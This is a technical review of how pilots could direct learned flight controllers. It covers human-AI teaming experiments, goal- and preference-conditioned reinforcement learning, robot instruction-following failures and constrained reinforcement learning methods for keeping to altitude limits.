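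The agent followed hand-written heuristics that guaranteed a response to each command, so the experiment tested the interface and not a learned policy.

Players spent more than 70 percent of the time in Priorities. Some steered the agent from point to point and others never sent it a command in four rounds, but the level of control made no significant difference to the team's score. Seven players micromanaged the agent so much that they neglected their own aircraft. They often became overwhelmed, and some took heavy damage or failed the round.

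One group read a six-page description of the agent before the game, another practiced with it, and a third did neither. Their average scores were almost the same. Six players who had not practiced with the agent said they hesitated to use Auto because they did not understand it and would not risk experimenting during the main rounds. Even the better-prepared groups averaged fewer than two correct answers to three questions about what the agent would do, although its rules were simple. Most participants considered the formulas behind Auto too complex to be useful during play.

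An agent can also adapt to what a person is already doing, without waiting for a command. In *Human-AI Collaboration* (Mayer, Song and colleagues, 2025), 287 people played an online game in which they and a rule-based agent intercepted moving targets for points. The baseline agent, Ignorant, ignored the player's choices. A second agent, Omit, used the same planning method but excluded the target the player had clicked and any others the player would collect on the way. Three further agents built on Omit. Divide stayed in the half of the area away from the player, Delay paused between targets, and Bottom-Feeder went for the least valuable targets.

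Each participant tried two agents and chose a favorite, first in one version of the game and then in another with a different number of targets. With at most 5 targets on the screen, participants chose Omit in 65 percent of its pairings and Ignorant in 20 percent. With up to 15 targets, the figures were 62 and 23 percent. Yet the teams scored almost the same with either agent, so Omit's added constraint lowered scores little, if at all.

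Other constraints suited only some conditions. Bottom-Feeder was the favorite when targets were scarce, at 67 percent, but fell to 44 percent when there were many and the low-value ones were not worth collecting. A pilot's limit could likewise reduce performance slightly on one descent and greatly on another. These agents inferred the constraint from the player's clicks, and the player could not state or lift it, so the study is more relevant to how much performance is lost by deferring to a person than to whether a person can direct an agent.

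### The cost of giving directions

Each additional way of directing automation gives pilots something else to learn and remember, and another way to make mistakes. Sarter and Woods made a similar point about adding modes to conventional cockpits, and an assistant with plays, policies and adjustable weights could be harder to keep track of than an autopilot. The seven micromanagers are evidence for this objection.

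In a simulator study by Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, *Towards safe collaboration between autonomous pilots and human crews* (2024), a person who was not a pilot worked with an automated pilot on a maritime surveillance mission. In one version, the person had to intervene to keep the aircraft from flying over dangerous ships. In the other, the automated pilot avoided them by itself. The aircraft suffered less damage in the second version, but the missions took longer. Participants in a related experiment, *Joint ISR Collab with Autonomous Pilots* (2024), nevertheless wanted to keep their authority while receiving help.

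On the other side, Miller and Parasuraman argue that delegation can keep workload manageable because operators decide how much detail to give. NASA's ground-station experiment supports this to some extent. Battiste and colleagues report that workload fell on both subjective ratings and an eye-movement measure, but the version with lower workload also included an electronic checklist, which may account for some of the reduction. The cockpit experiment is weak evidence that delegation reduces workload, because the paper's abstract states that pilots reported less workload but its results section reports no difference. It does suggest that the added controls were not a large burden in short scenarios.

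Pilots could also make new errors. Those in the cockpit experiment asked for better labels on the sliders that set the weights, which suggests that they could not always tell what a slider position meant. A pilot might also raise the weight on medical facilities for one diversion and forget to lower it for the next. Calling a new play offers some protection against this because it loads that play's preset weights.

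Miller (2014), in *Delegation and transparency*, points out that automation saves people no work if they have to follow everything it does and why. Miller proposes that what the operator has delegated should determine what the automation reports. If a pilot had set an altitude limit, the automation would then report that the aircraft might break it, but not every small correction during the descent.

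These studies support assistants that can continue without instructions but accept a brief one when the pilot has something to add. Most players in the Bowers experiment worked roughly this way, setting priorities and letting the agent choose the path. The evidence for pilots is more limited because the cockpit trials were short and the largest experiments used games.

### Requirements for designers

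Kirwan turns concerns like these into 165 requirements, phrased as questions for a design team, and 51 of them overlap with EASA's guidance. Several cover whether the human can direct the AI, including whether the human can reject a task when the AI controls how tasks are shared out, can monitor and adjust the AI's goals and priorities, and makes the final decision if the two can negotiate. Another requirement covers whether the human would have enough information to take control safely if the AI handed it over unexpectedly.

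The teams behind three HAIKU prototypes each spent about a day on the questions. The exercise raised 27 issues for a cockpit aid that helps a startled pilot recover after an event such as a lightning strike. One was how the display should show whether the aid was on or off. The SafeTeam project's *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* is for designers without expertise in human factors. It takes them through the existing tasks, then the division of work between people and automation, and finally the risks of the proposed design.

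Both methods can expose a missing control before anyone builds the system. They are less useful for finding a control that exists but has the wrong effect. A team could answer "yes" to the question about adjusting priorities because the display has a priority slider, even if moving it barely changes how a learned policy flies.

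## Can a learned controller take a new goal or preference in flight?

A priority slider on a cockpit display is useful only if the network has an input for the priority and was trained with different values of it. Policies trained this way are called conditioned policies, and they take a goal or preference as an input alongside the state. The pilot can change that input at any moment, and the network uses the new value in its next calculation. Whether the aircraft then does what the pilot wanted depends on what the policy was trained on.

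### Training on many goals

An ordinary learned policy computes an action from the state alone, *a*(*s*). A goal-conditioned policy computes *a*(*s*, *g*), where *g* is a goal such as a heading of 120 degrees, so it can turn right for one goal and left for another from the same state. The training program draws a goal at random for each practice flight and rewards the policy for reaching that one. It looks for the policy that maximizes

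$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{g \sim p(g)}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t} R_{t+1}(g)\right]$$

This is the earlier formula for reward, now averaged over goals as well as flights. The designers choose *p*(*g*), which sets how often each goal comes up. Goals that rarely come up have little influence on the finished network, and goals that never come up have none.

Two ideas underlie most of this work. A value function estimates how much reward will follow from a given state. In 2015, Schaul and colleagues introduced the universal value function, which also takes the goal as an input, so that practice on one goal could help with others. In 2017, Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced hindsight relabeling, which lets a policy learn from failed attempts. If the policy should have turned to a heading of 120 degrees but stopped at 105, the program relabels that flight as a successful turn to 105.

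Flight researchers had separated goals from skills before that. *Goal-Directed Learning to Fly* describes a system that learned which goals to set and how to achieve them by copying flights in a simulator. It could then reuse its maneuvers on a flight path that also included new maneuvers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs Using Proximal Policy Optimization* (Bøhn, Coates and colleagues, 2019) describes a learned controller that brought a simulated drone to the requested roll, pitch and airspeed. It succeeded from more starting conditions than a conventional controller did.

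*VVC-Gym* (Gong, Feng and colleagues, 2025) sets a much broader task, requiring a simulated fixed-wing drone to match any requested speed, climb angle and heading. In the harder of two versions, the goals run from an 85-degree dive to an 85-degree climb, with headings up to 170 degrees to either side. The drone has 40 seconds to reach the goal and must stay close to it for one second.

| Method | Success on the harder version (%) |
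|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone (better of two algorithms) | 1 |
| With hindsight relabeling | 8 |
| Imitating recorded flights first, then reinforcement learning | 38 |
| The same, with more and better recordings | 72 |

The best learned policy clearly outperformed a simple hand-designed controller, which reached about 20 percent of the goals, but it still missed more than one goal in four. No airline pilot would ask for most of these maneuvers. On an easier version, a policy that sent its commands through a conventional control law succeeded 90 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for one that moved the control surfaces directly.

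Holding a goal proved harder than reaching it. Gong and colleagues reported an 84 percent success rate when an attempt needed only a single time step on target, but 22 percent for policies trained and tested to stay on target for three seconds. A pilot who sets a heading expects the aircraft to hold it for minutes, much longer than either test required.

Two projects use goals that change continuously. *FALCON-S* (2026), a simulator and training suite for fixed-wing aircraft, includes a policy that receives a stream of bank, climb-rate and airspeed commands and operates all four actuators with no autopilot in between. Its designers chose climb rate over pitch because the same pitch can produce different climb rates at different airspeeds. Cilan, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *Perfecting Aircraft Maneuvers with Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies at Turkish Aerospace to fly aerobatics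 in simulated F-16 and Hürjet jets by following new attitude and speed targets at every step. They also added an input that makes a loop bigger or smaller by changing how long it takes. When they varied the duration without giving the network this input, they had trouble getting training to converge on an acceptable policy.

A pilot could direct these policies by choosing a heading, climb rate and speed, much as pilots already direct an autopilot from the mode control panel. The policies have no input for a request such as "go to the other airport", so a planner would first have to convert it into a series of headings, climb rates and speeds.

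### A weight as an input

A request for a smooth ride has no target value that the aircraft can reach and hold. Multi-objective reinforcement learning handles such requests by keeping a separate reward for each aim, such as time or comfort, and combining the rewards with weights.

The simplest way to offer a choice of weights is to train a separate policy for each. *Integrated Noise and Safety Management in UAM* (2025), a study of small aircraft flying over cities, did this to compare noise, energy use and vertical separation, training for 10,000 iterations per setting. *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control* (2026) describes three drone policies: a baseline, a faster one for acrobatics and a slower one for inspection. A pilot could switch between policies like these but could not ask for behavior between them.

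A preference-conditioned policy takes the weight *w* as an input and computes *a*(*s*, *w*). The training program draws a random *w* for each practice flight and uses it to calculate the reward, so the network learns to fly differently for different weights. A pilot facing the earlier choice between a route through cloud and a detour could then raise *w* from 1 to 2 on the way down, and a well-trained policy would take the detour. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates why this is useful with a robot that may do best to move fast while it has plenty of energy and carefully when its energy runs low.

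The weight may still not have the effect the pilot intends. In *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control*, Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026) trained a single policy over random preferences and proved that a common training step can distort them. Training programs often rescale rewards to a standard spread. Combining the rewards before rescaling preserves the preference, but rescaling each reward separately changes the weights' relative influence. Suppose flight time typically varies by 1 minute and bumpiness by 2 units. Dividing each by its own spread halves the influence of bumpiness, so a pilot who enters *w* = 1 gets the descent for *w* = 0.5. The spreads also shift as the policy changes, so designers cannot correct for them with one fixed factor.

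This fails the second test from the opening section, which is whether the system interprets a directive as the pilot meant it. A tester who checked only that the aircraft flew more smoothly as *w* rose would miss the failure.

### The descent that no weight selects

Even a perfectly trained policy can leave out the descent a pilot wants, because of the way a weighted sum works. Suppose that three descents are available:

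| Descent | Minutes | Bumpiness | Total at *w* = 0.25 | Total at *w* = 0.75 | Total at *w* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 6 | 21.5 | 24.5 | 29 |
| B | 23 | 2 | 23.5 | 24.5 | 26 |
| C | 22 | 4.5 | 23.1 | 25.4 | 28.75 |

The policy minimizes minutes plus *w* times bumpiness. A has the lowest total when *w* is below 0.75, B has the lowest when *w* is above 0.75, and they tie at 0.75. C never has the lowest total, because it beats A only when *w* is above 1.33 and beats B only when *w* is below 0.4.

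C is still a reasonable choice. It is smoother than A and faster than B, so neither beats it on both counts. A pilot who must land within 22 minutes and wants the smoothest ride possible in that time would pick C. Researchers call such an option Pareto-optimal, meaning that no alternative is at least as good on every count and better on at least one.

On a graph of minutes against bumpiness, a straight line from A to B passes through 3.3 units of bumpiness at 22 minutes. C also takes 22 minutes but has 4.5 units, so it lies on the worse side of the line. A weighted sum cannot select it, because it can select only the corners of the outline that such lines form, called the convex hull. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026), which trains truck-driving policies to balance safety, time and energy, therefore aims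 for the options on this hull. Losing C might not matter to an airline planning thousands of flights, since flying A on a third of descents and B on the rest would average 22 minutes and only 3.3 units of bumpiness, but a pilot with one descent to fly cannot use that average.

Other formulas can select C. One measures how far each descent falls short of the best available time and bumpiness, here 20 minutes and 2 units, and picks the descent whose larger shortfall is smallest. The shortfalls are 0 and 4 for A, 3 and 0 for B, and 2 and 2.5 for C, so it picks C. A pilot could also set a maximum bumpiness of 5 and ask for the fastest descent that meets it, which requires a policy trained to respect limits. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds the reward from data on users' preferences and proves that preferences can lead to policies anywhere on the Pareto frontier,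 the full set of Pareto-optimal options. This would help designers who know before training that people like C, but the pilot would still need a way to ask for C during the flight.

### How people rated a partner they could adjust

In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) studied what people think of learned policies with explicit controls. They used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two chefs fill a pot with onions, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. The player controlled one chef and a learned policy controlled the other.

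Both chefs always earned a point for each delivery. During training, the policy received extra rewards for three of its own actions: putting an onion in the pot, plating a soup and delivering it. The training program drew a random weight for each of these rewards at the start of every game, and the network received the weights as inputs. A negative weight turned the reward into a penalty. In the experiments with people, McDonald and Gonzalez used only three values, -1, 0 and 1, and labeled them "Discourage", "Neutral" and "Encourage".

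In their first experiment, 59 people played with this policy and with one trained the standard way, by playing with copies of itself. The controls were hidden and set to neutral. Teams with the new policy delivered significantly more soup in four of the five kitchens, and players preferred it in the same four. So training a policy to accept different settings did not make it a worse partner in this experiment. McDonald and Gonzalez attribute the better results to the variety of partners the policy trained with, since the other chef also had random weights.

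In the second experiment, 116 people played with three versions of the policy. They could choose the settings of one, could see but not change those of another, and had no information about those of the third. After each round, they rated their partner on a scale that the analysis divided into 21 steps.

| Adjustable partner compared with | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner with hidden settings | +2.09 | +1.55 | +1.39 |
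| Partner with visible but fixed settings | +0.01 | +0.94 | +0.83 |

These differences are adjusted for the team's score, so players did not simply prefer the partner that helped them win. Players seem to have found the partner more predictable because they could see its settings, since being able to change them made it no more predictable. Being able to change the settings did make the partner seem more effective and enjoyable. Players also gave higher ratings when they thought the partner had followed its settings, and this effect was stronger when they had chosen the settings themselves. In three kitchens, they tended to encourage one behavior and discourage the other, even though different settings would have scored as well or better.

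The study shows that people value such controls, but it provides less evidence on whether the controls work. The third test is whether the system acts on a directive, and McDonald and Gonzalez measured players' impressions of this by asking whether the partner had followed its settings. Players chose the adjustable partner's settings before each round and could not change them during play, whereas a pilot who wants a smoother ride usually realizes it during the descent.

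### Goals the policy has not practiced

A policy may handle a goal outside its training range, but designers can't count on it. Cilan and colleagues trained most of their aerobatic policies from a starting altitude of 4,000 ft. The policy for a vertical loop also worked from other altitudes, probably because each practice loop had taken the aircraft through a wide range of altitudes. A lateral loop stays at roughly one altitude, and starting at a different one disturbed that maneuver significantly unless the policy had been trained at several altitudes.

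Training ranges can be narrow. *MuJoCo-Drones-Gym* (2026), a drone simulator, has a velocity-tracking task that draws each component of the target velocity between -0.5 and 0.5 meters per second. If an operator set a component to 5, the network would still produce an action, but nothing in its training indicates what that action would be.

Gaps can also appear inside the range. In *Improving the Continuity of Goal-Achievement Ability via Policy Self-Regularization*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked whether an aircraft that can turn right by 30 degrees can also turn by 30.1. With a tolerance of 1 degree, it could succeed by repeating the 30-degree turn. Yet according to the paper's slides, standard algorithms typically succeeded on fewer than 60 percent of goals close to one they could already achieve. Robot arms had the same problem. Gong and colleagues added a training penalty that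 applied when the policy's behavior for two neighboring goals differed by more than a small margin, which raised success well above 60 percent.

This finding bears on the third test and complicates certification. Engineers who check a conventional heading mode at 30 degrees have good reason to expect the same behavior at 30.1, because the same written rule produces both. With a learned policy, they would also have to test the goals in between or show that training had closed the gaps.

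A preference can also go out of range without any visible sign. *The Operable Pareto Front* (2026) describes a single policy for scheduling drones that process data for users on the ground, with an input that trades delay against energy. Setting the input beyond the range the drones can achieve has no further effect. In the three-descent example, a pilot who raises *w* from 2 to 10 gets descent B both times. B may well be the smoothest descent available, but unless the display reports that the limit has been reached, the pilot can't tell whether that is the reason or the slider is broken. The fourth test, whether the system notifies the pilot when it cannot comply, covers this case.

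### A goal changed halfway through

Suppose the policy is in a steep right turn toward the original airport when the pilot selects the other airport, which is to the left. During training, the goal usually stayed the same for a whole flight, so the network may have trained on thousands of steep right turns, nearly all with the goal on the right. It has had little training in leaving such a turn for a goal on the left.

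There is little direct evidence from flight. *VVC-Gym* describes a simulated flight in which the researchers gave a trained policy three goals in turn, and the drone turned, accelerated and climbed as requested. They had chosen the goals and their order in advance to make a sensible maneuver, and they did not interrupt the turn with a contradictory request.

Researchers have measured interruptions much more carefully with robot arms. These arms mostly use vision-language-action models, networks that take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. *DeRail* (2026) reports tests in which the instruction changed while the arm was already carrying out another task. For π0.5, one of five models tested, success at the new task depended heavily on when the change came:

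| Time step of the change | Success without the fix (%) | Success with the fix (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.0 | 96.7 |
| 15 | 73.3 | 85.6 |
| 20 | 52.2 | 62.2 |
| 25 | 34.4 | 44.4 |

The testers had deleted any movements still queued from the old instruction, so leftover commands cannot explain the decline. In a separate test, they trained a policy on the instruction "remain still" and then gave that instruction partway through a task. The arm often failed to stop, and when the gripper was already near an object, it tended to grasp it anyway.

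The fix needs no retraining. The program runs the network with the new instruction, and again with instructions for tasks that may be pulling the arm off course, which often include the old instruction. It then exaggerates the difference between the resulting actions. In the turn example, suppose the network would bank 5 degrees left for the new airport and 2 degrees right for the old one. The two differ by 7 degrees, and adding half of that to the new command gives a bank of 8.5 degrees left. This helps only if the goal still affects the network's output. It also produces commands that the network never generated, and the paper describes optional caps to keep them from becoming excessive.

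*Causeway* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined why late changes fail by testing three models on 71 pairs of tasks involving different objects, with the switch made at three different times. The robot arms could do the second task from its normal starting position but succeeded only 3 to 26 percent of the time after a switch. As the gripper approached an object, the effect of a changed instruction on the arm's movement fell to between a tenth and a hundredth of what it had been, although the network's internal state still reflected the new instruction. Steering the arm back to a position from which it had practiced the second task raised success to between 47 and 65 percent.

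A robot arm can often back away and start again, but an aircraft that is below the ridge line, slow and already turning may have no safe way back to a familiar state. Designers would therefore do better to include mid-task goal changes in training. *SwitchVLA* (2025) supports this approach with tests on two-armed robots. When the instruction changed mid-task, a standard model dropped objects and failed to follow the new instruction, while a policy trained to account for progress through the task largely avoided these failures. For a flight policy, the training program could pick a new goal at random moments in each practice flight.

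These experiments all concern the third test, and they show that a controller that passes it at the start of a maneuver may still fail it in the middle.

### When the network disregards its goal

A network may make little use of its goal input even when nobody interrupts it. If every practice flight over the ridge ends at the same airport, the aircraft's position already reveals the destination, so the network can do well in training without using the goal.

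*LangForce* (2026) compared two robot policies on 24 simulated household tasks. The policy trained with instructions succeeded 47.8 percent of the time, and the one that never received any succeeded 44.6 percent of the time, because the scene alone usually showed which task to do. A tester who saw only the success rates might easily conclude that both policies could follow instructions.

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, ran a paired test that kept the scene the same and changed only the object named in the instruction, choosing another that was visible and within reach. In simulation, four models went for the original object in 86.5 to 98.3 percent of trials and for the requested one in at most 13 percent. Two of the models did little better on real robots. Yet a simple statistical readout of the networks' internal activity could accurately identify the requested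 object. Checking that the new goal has reached the network and is represented correctly therefore covers only the first two tests, and doesn't show that the arm will act on the goal, which is the third.

The flight policies described above may be less prone to this. The robot models learned largely by copying demonstrations in which the scene tended to indicate the task. A flight simulator can draw goals such as headings at random, independently of the starting state, so a policy that ignored them would earn a poor reward. The robot results also suggest that training data matter in this way. On a set of tasks that share one scene, replacing the instruction with a random sentence cut the success rate of π0.5 from 98 to 12 percent, so the model clearly relied on its instructions there.

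Better training and extra processing help too. *APT* (2026) trains the part of the network that produces movement before adding language. On the test set where the difference was largest, the resulting policy went for the correct target 82 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for π0.5. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports consistent gains from combining a normal model's output with the output of a model that receives no instruction. But a pilot would still find it hard to use a goal input that works four times out of five.

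None of these policies has a way to signal that it cannot comply. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports that a robot model given the instruction "xxx" carried out the task it had memorized for that scene. When the testers removed the bottle it was supposed to pick up, the arm still grasped at the spot where the bottle normally stood. A separate check might catch some of these cases. Wang and colleagues found that switching to a new task tended to fail when the arm's position was unlike any in that task's demonstrations. A program can calculate this difference before the arm moves, and they used it to plan a path back to positions like those in the demonstrations. On a flight deck, a similar comparison could trigger an "unable" message while the pilot still has time to choose something else.

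## Can training make a learned controller keep to a limit?

A pilot who says "stay above 8,000 ft until past the ridge" does not want the aircraft to descend early to save time. The conditioned policies described so far cannot represent this as a strict limit. Their training adds up rewards and penalties, so even if designers penalize flight below 8,000 ft, the finished policy may go lower whenever the reward for saving time exceeds the penalty. Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the limit separate from the reward, but in its usual form it limits an average over many flights.

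### A budget for crossing the floor

The standard formulation is the constrained Markov decision process. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, describe it as an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with added cost functions, each with its own limit. At every step the simulation returns a cost *c*<sub>t</sub> alongside the reward, and the designers set a budget *d* for the total. Leaving out the discounting of later costs, training looks for the policy that solves

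$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c_t\right] \le d$$

For the descent, the cost of a flight can be the furthest the aircraft drops below 8,000 ft before it passes the ridge, or zero if it stays above. The simulation can add up this cost step by step, counting each foot below 8,000 ft only the first time the aircraft sinks through it.

The budget applies only to the average. A policy that goes 500 ft below the floor on one flight in 100, and stays at or above it on the other 99, has an average excursion of 500/100 = 5 ft, so it meets a budget of 5 ft. A policy that goes 5 ft below the floor on every flight meets the same budget, although 500 ft might be enough to hit the ridge and 5 ft probably is not.

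Expected constraint satisfaction means meeting a limit on average over many flights. The pilot asked for hard constraint satisfaction, which means the aircraft respects the limit at every moment of every flight, under stated assumptions. Designers choose which kind applies to each limit. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026) simulates a vehicle with a hard limit on load factor, the ratio of lift to weight, and soft limits on altitude. Breaking the load factor limit ends the flight at once, but the flight continues after the vehicle crosses an altitude limit.

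### A price that training adjusts

The Lagrangian method turns the budget back into a price but lets the training program find the price. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the problem as

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \left[ J(\pi) - \lambda \left( J_C(\pi) - d \right) \right]$$

where λ is the price of one unit of cost. The program repeats three steps:

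1. It flies a batch of practice descents and measures their average cost.
2. It adjusts the policy to earn more reward after subtracting λ times the cost.
3. It raises λ if the average cost was over budget and lowers it, though never below zero, if the cost was under budget.

Suppose a shortcut takes 14 minutes and dips 500 ft below the floor, while the normal descent takes 17 minutes and stays above it. The reward subtracts a point per minute, and the budget is 5 ft. With λ at 0.004 points per foot, the shortcut has a total penalty of 14 + 2 = 16, compared with 17 for the normal descent, so training favors the shortcut. The shortcut is 495 ft over budget, so λ rises, say to 0.009. This raises the shortcut's penalty to 18.5, and training favors the normal descent. But the normal descent is 5 ft under budget, so λ slowly falls, and once it drops below 0.006, training favors the shortcut again.

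*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) notes that the method converges to the optimal policy in the limit of infinite data. In this example, the optimal policy takes the shortcut on exactly one flight in 100, which uses up the 5 ft budget and saves an average of 1.8 seconds per flight. Training for maximum reward will use whatever the budget allows, so the gap between the average and the floor matters in practice.

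*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) found a similar result in a simulated double pendulum. Standard methods kept the average cost within the limit by prioritizing the task from some starting positions and safety from others. In an aircraft, the flights that go below the floor might likewise all start from the same position.

Training can also oscillate near the limit. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that these oscillations made it hard for most of the algorithms it compared to find a consistently safe policy.

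### Checking the budget at every update

Constrained policy optimization, introduced by Achiam and colleagues, applies the limit at every update instead of waiting for a penalty to rise. After each batch of practice flights, it estimates how small changes to the policy would affect both the reward and the limited quantity. It then picks the change with the highest estimated reward among those estimated to stay within the limit. These estimates are reliable only near the current policy, so the method also restricts how far the policy can move in one update, to an average distance of at most δ.

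Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on how far an update can overshoot:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here γ is the discount factor, and ε is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, from choosing an action by the new policy instead of the old one. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the fraction is about 1,400 times ε. If ε were just 1 ft, the bound on the average excursion would be 1,405 ft for a 5 ft budget. Real updates usually stay well below this bound, but the proof gives a pilot little assurance that the controller will keep to the limit. The proof also assumes exact estimates, which no finite number of practice flights can provide.

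Both methods were still in use in 2026. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) calls the Lagrangian approach the most commonly used algorithm in the field, and many newer methods extend one of the two. Some aim for a budget of zero, some apply the limit to the worst flights instead of the average, and others let the user change the limit after training.

### Setting the budget to zero

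If the budget is the problem, designers could set it to zero. Costs are never negative, so their average can be zero only if practically every flight has zero cost. In theory, a zero budget therefore turns a limit on expected cost into a hard limit.

In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) tested 11 methods with this target on Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robot tasks. The robot must avoid hazards or stay inside a boundary in the Circle, Push and Goal tasks, and keep to a speed limit in the Velocity tasks. The table gives the percentage of episodes with at least one violation for their own method and two older ones, averaged over five training runs.

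| Task | SB-TRPO | Constrained policy optimization | A Lagrangian method (PPO-Lagrangian) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 1 | 1 | 14 |
| Point Push | 21 | 23 | 41 |
| Car Push | 29 | 7 | 35 |
| Point Goal | 32 | 14 | 53 |
| Car Goal | 34 | 18 | 55 |
| Hopper Velocity | 0 | 0 | 42 |
| Swimmer Velocity | 2 | 1 | 43 |

Constrained policy optimization looks safest on several tasks, but its average reward was negative on five of the seven, so it mostly kept the robot safe without completing the task. Once it exceeds the cost limit, its updates aim only to reduce cost, and it can get stuck at that stage. Each SB-TRPO update aims for 75 percent of the greatest cost reduction available and uses the remaining freedom to improve the reward. SB-TRPO earned positive rewards on all seven tasks, but still broke the limit in about a third of episodes on the two Goal tasks. On Car Goal, every method broke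 the limit in at least 11 percent of episodes.

Wagner and colleagues explain why a cost limit of zero is hard to meet in practice. With the Lagrangian method, the penalty weight can only rise, because the average cost can never fall below zero. The result then depends heavily on the starting weight, which can be too low to prevent violations or so high that the robot hardly does its task. All the methods also have fewer violations to learn from as the policy improves. Raising the limit to 15 did not solve this, as the older methods became much less safe on the easier tasks and gained little reward.

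These results come from ground and walking robots in tasks that researchers designed to be difficult, so the percentages can't be used to predict how often an aircraft would break an altitude floor. They do show that a policy trained with a target of zero violations can still break a limit often.

### Limiting the worst flights

Another approach constrains the worst flights, the small share in which the limited quantity is highest. A chance constraint caps the probability of exceeding the limit. A constraint on conditional value at risk (CVaR) caps the average of the limited quantity over the worst flights, for example the worst 1 percent.

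The policy that dips 500 ft on one flight in 100 has a CVaR of 500 ft at the 1 percent level, so a 5 ft limit on CVaR would rule it out. The limit would still allow a policy that dips 500 ft a hundredth as often, on one flight in 10,000. Only one in 100 of that policy's worst 1 percent of flights breaks the floor, so the average dip across them is 5 ft.

Designers can tighten the level further, but training then has fewer violations to learn from. If a policy breaks the limit on one flight in 1,000, about nine in ten batches of 100 practice flights will contain no violation. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, show that the usual estimates of both measures become unstable as the permitted probability shrinks. Their method, an extension of constrained policy optimization, instead uses the mean and standard deviation of all the flights. By Cantelli's inequality,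 the probability that a quantity falls *k* or more standard deviations below its mean is at most 1/(1 + *k*²), whatever its distribution.

In their experiments, it was the only method that reliably met the chance constraint in all three test environments, but it requires a large safety margin. Suppose the lowest altitude on a descent varies with a standard deviation of 50 ft. To guarantee at most one violation in 1,000 this way, *k* must be about 31.6, so the average low point has to be 1,580 ft above the floor. To guarantee at most one in a billion, the average low point would have to be about 1.6 million ft (480 km) above the floor.

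If the altitudes followed a bell curve, a margin of six standard deviations, or 300 ft, would be enough to keep the chance of breaking the limit to one in a billion. But designers would have to know that the curve holds for events they have never seen, and Tangri and Calliess found that assuming a bell curve underestimated the risk in their experiments.

### A budget that each flight has to meet

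Sootla and colleagues drop the average altogether. Their method gives the policy an extra input, the remaining budget *z*, which starts at *d* and shrinks as the flight incurs costs:

$$z_{t+1} = z_t - c_t, \qquad z_0 = d$$

If *z* falls below zero, a large penalty replaces the normal reward at every remaining step, so a flight that stays within the budget cannot make up for one that exceeds it. If the penalty is infinite, any policy that avoids it meets the budget "almost surely", meaning with probability one. Sootla and colleagues illustrate the need for this with the example of landing an airplane, where a 99 percent chance of a safe landing may not be enough.

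A computer cannot train with an infinite penalty, so the paper's experiments used a finite one. On a pendulum task, all test runs of the paper's method stayed within budget, while the standard methods had some runs that exceeded it. On harder robot tasks, a few runs of the paper's method still went over. Raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced violations on the double pendulum, but some returned at 10,000 and above, which the paper attributes to numerical problems. The guarantee holds for the ideal problem, whose solution the trained network only approximates.

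The extra input also helps less with an altitude floor than with a limit that an aircraft uses up gradually, such as fuel. A policy can become more careful as the fuel runs down, but the pilot's budget for flight below 8,000 ft is zero from the start, and *z* stays at zero until the aircraft breaks the floor.

*Learning to Provably Satisfy High Relative Degree Constraints for Black-Box Systems* (2024) comes closer to what the pilot needs by building a hard limit into the policy. The policy has to slow the system's approach once it enters a buffer next to the limit. The paper demonstrates this on a simulated space shuttle landing. However, the method covers only one constraint, which the designers choose before training.

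### Limits that the pilot can change

With most constrained policies, a pilot can't change the limit in flight, just as a pilot couldn't change the fixed preference weight *w*. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that most existing approaches fix their constraints at design time. To follow a limit given in flight, a controller needs a limit-conditioned policy, which takes the limit *d* as an input and computes *a*(*s*, *d*).

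Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots with cost limits of 20, 40 and 60 and tested them at 13 limits from 10 to 70. Their program first learns to estimate reward and cost for any limit in the range, including ones it has not practiced. From these estimates it calculates good actions for many limits, then trains one policy to reproduce them. They compared this method with adding the limit to the inputs of a standard method, and with blending the outputs of policies trained for fixed limits. The table shows how far the cost exceeded the limit on average, using the better of two versions of each alternative.

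| Task | Yao and colleagues | Limit added as an input | Blend of fixed-limit policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 0.59 | 2.81 | 3.11 |
| Car-Circle | 1.60 | 12.18 | 7.84 |
| Drone-Circle | 0.32 | 13.24 | 0.45 |
| Drone-Run | 0.23 | 8.66 | 9.46 |
| Ant-Run | 3.13 | 8.47 | 0.22 |

Adding an input was not enough, at least when training used only three limits. Blending did well on two tasks but earned far less reward on Drone-Circle. The new method had the smallest excess over the limits on four of the five tasks, but those limits still applied to expected cost.

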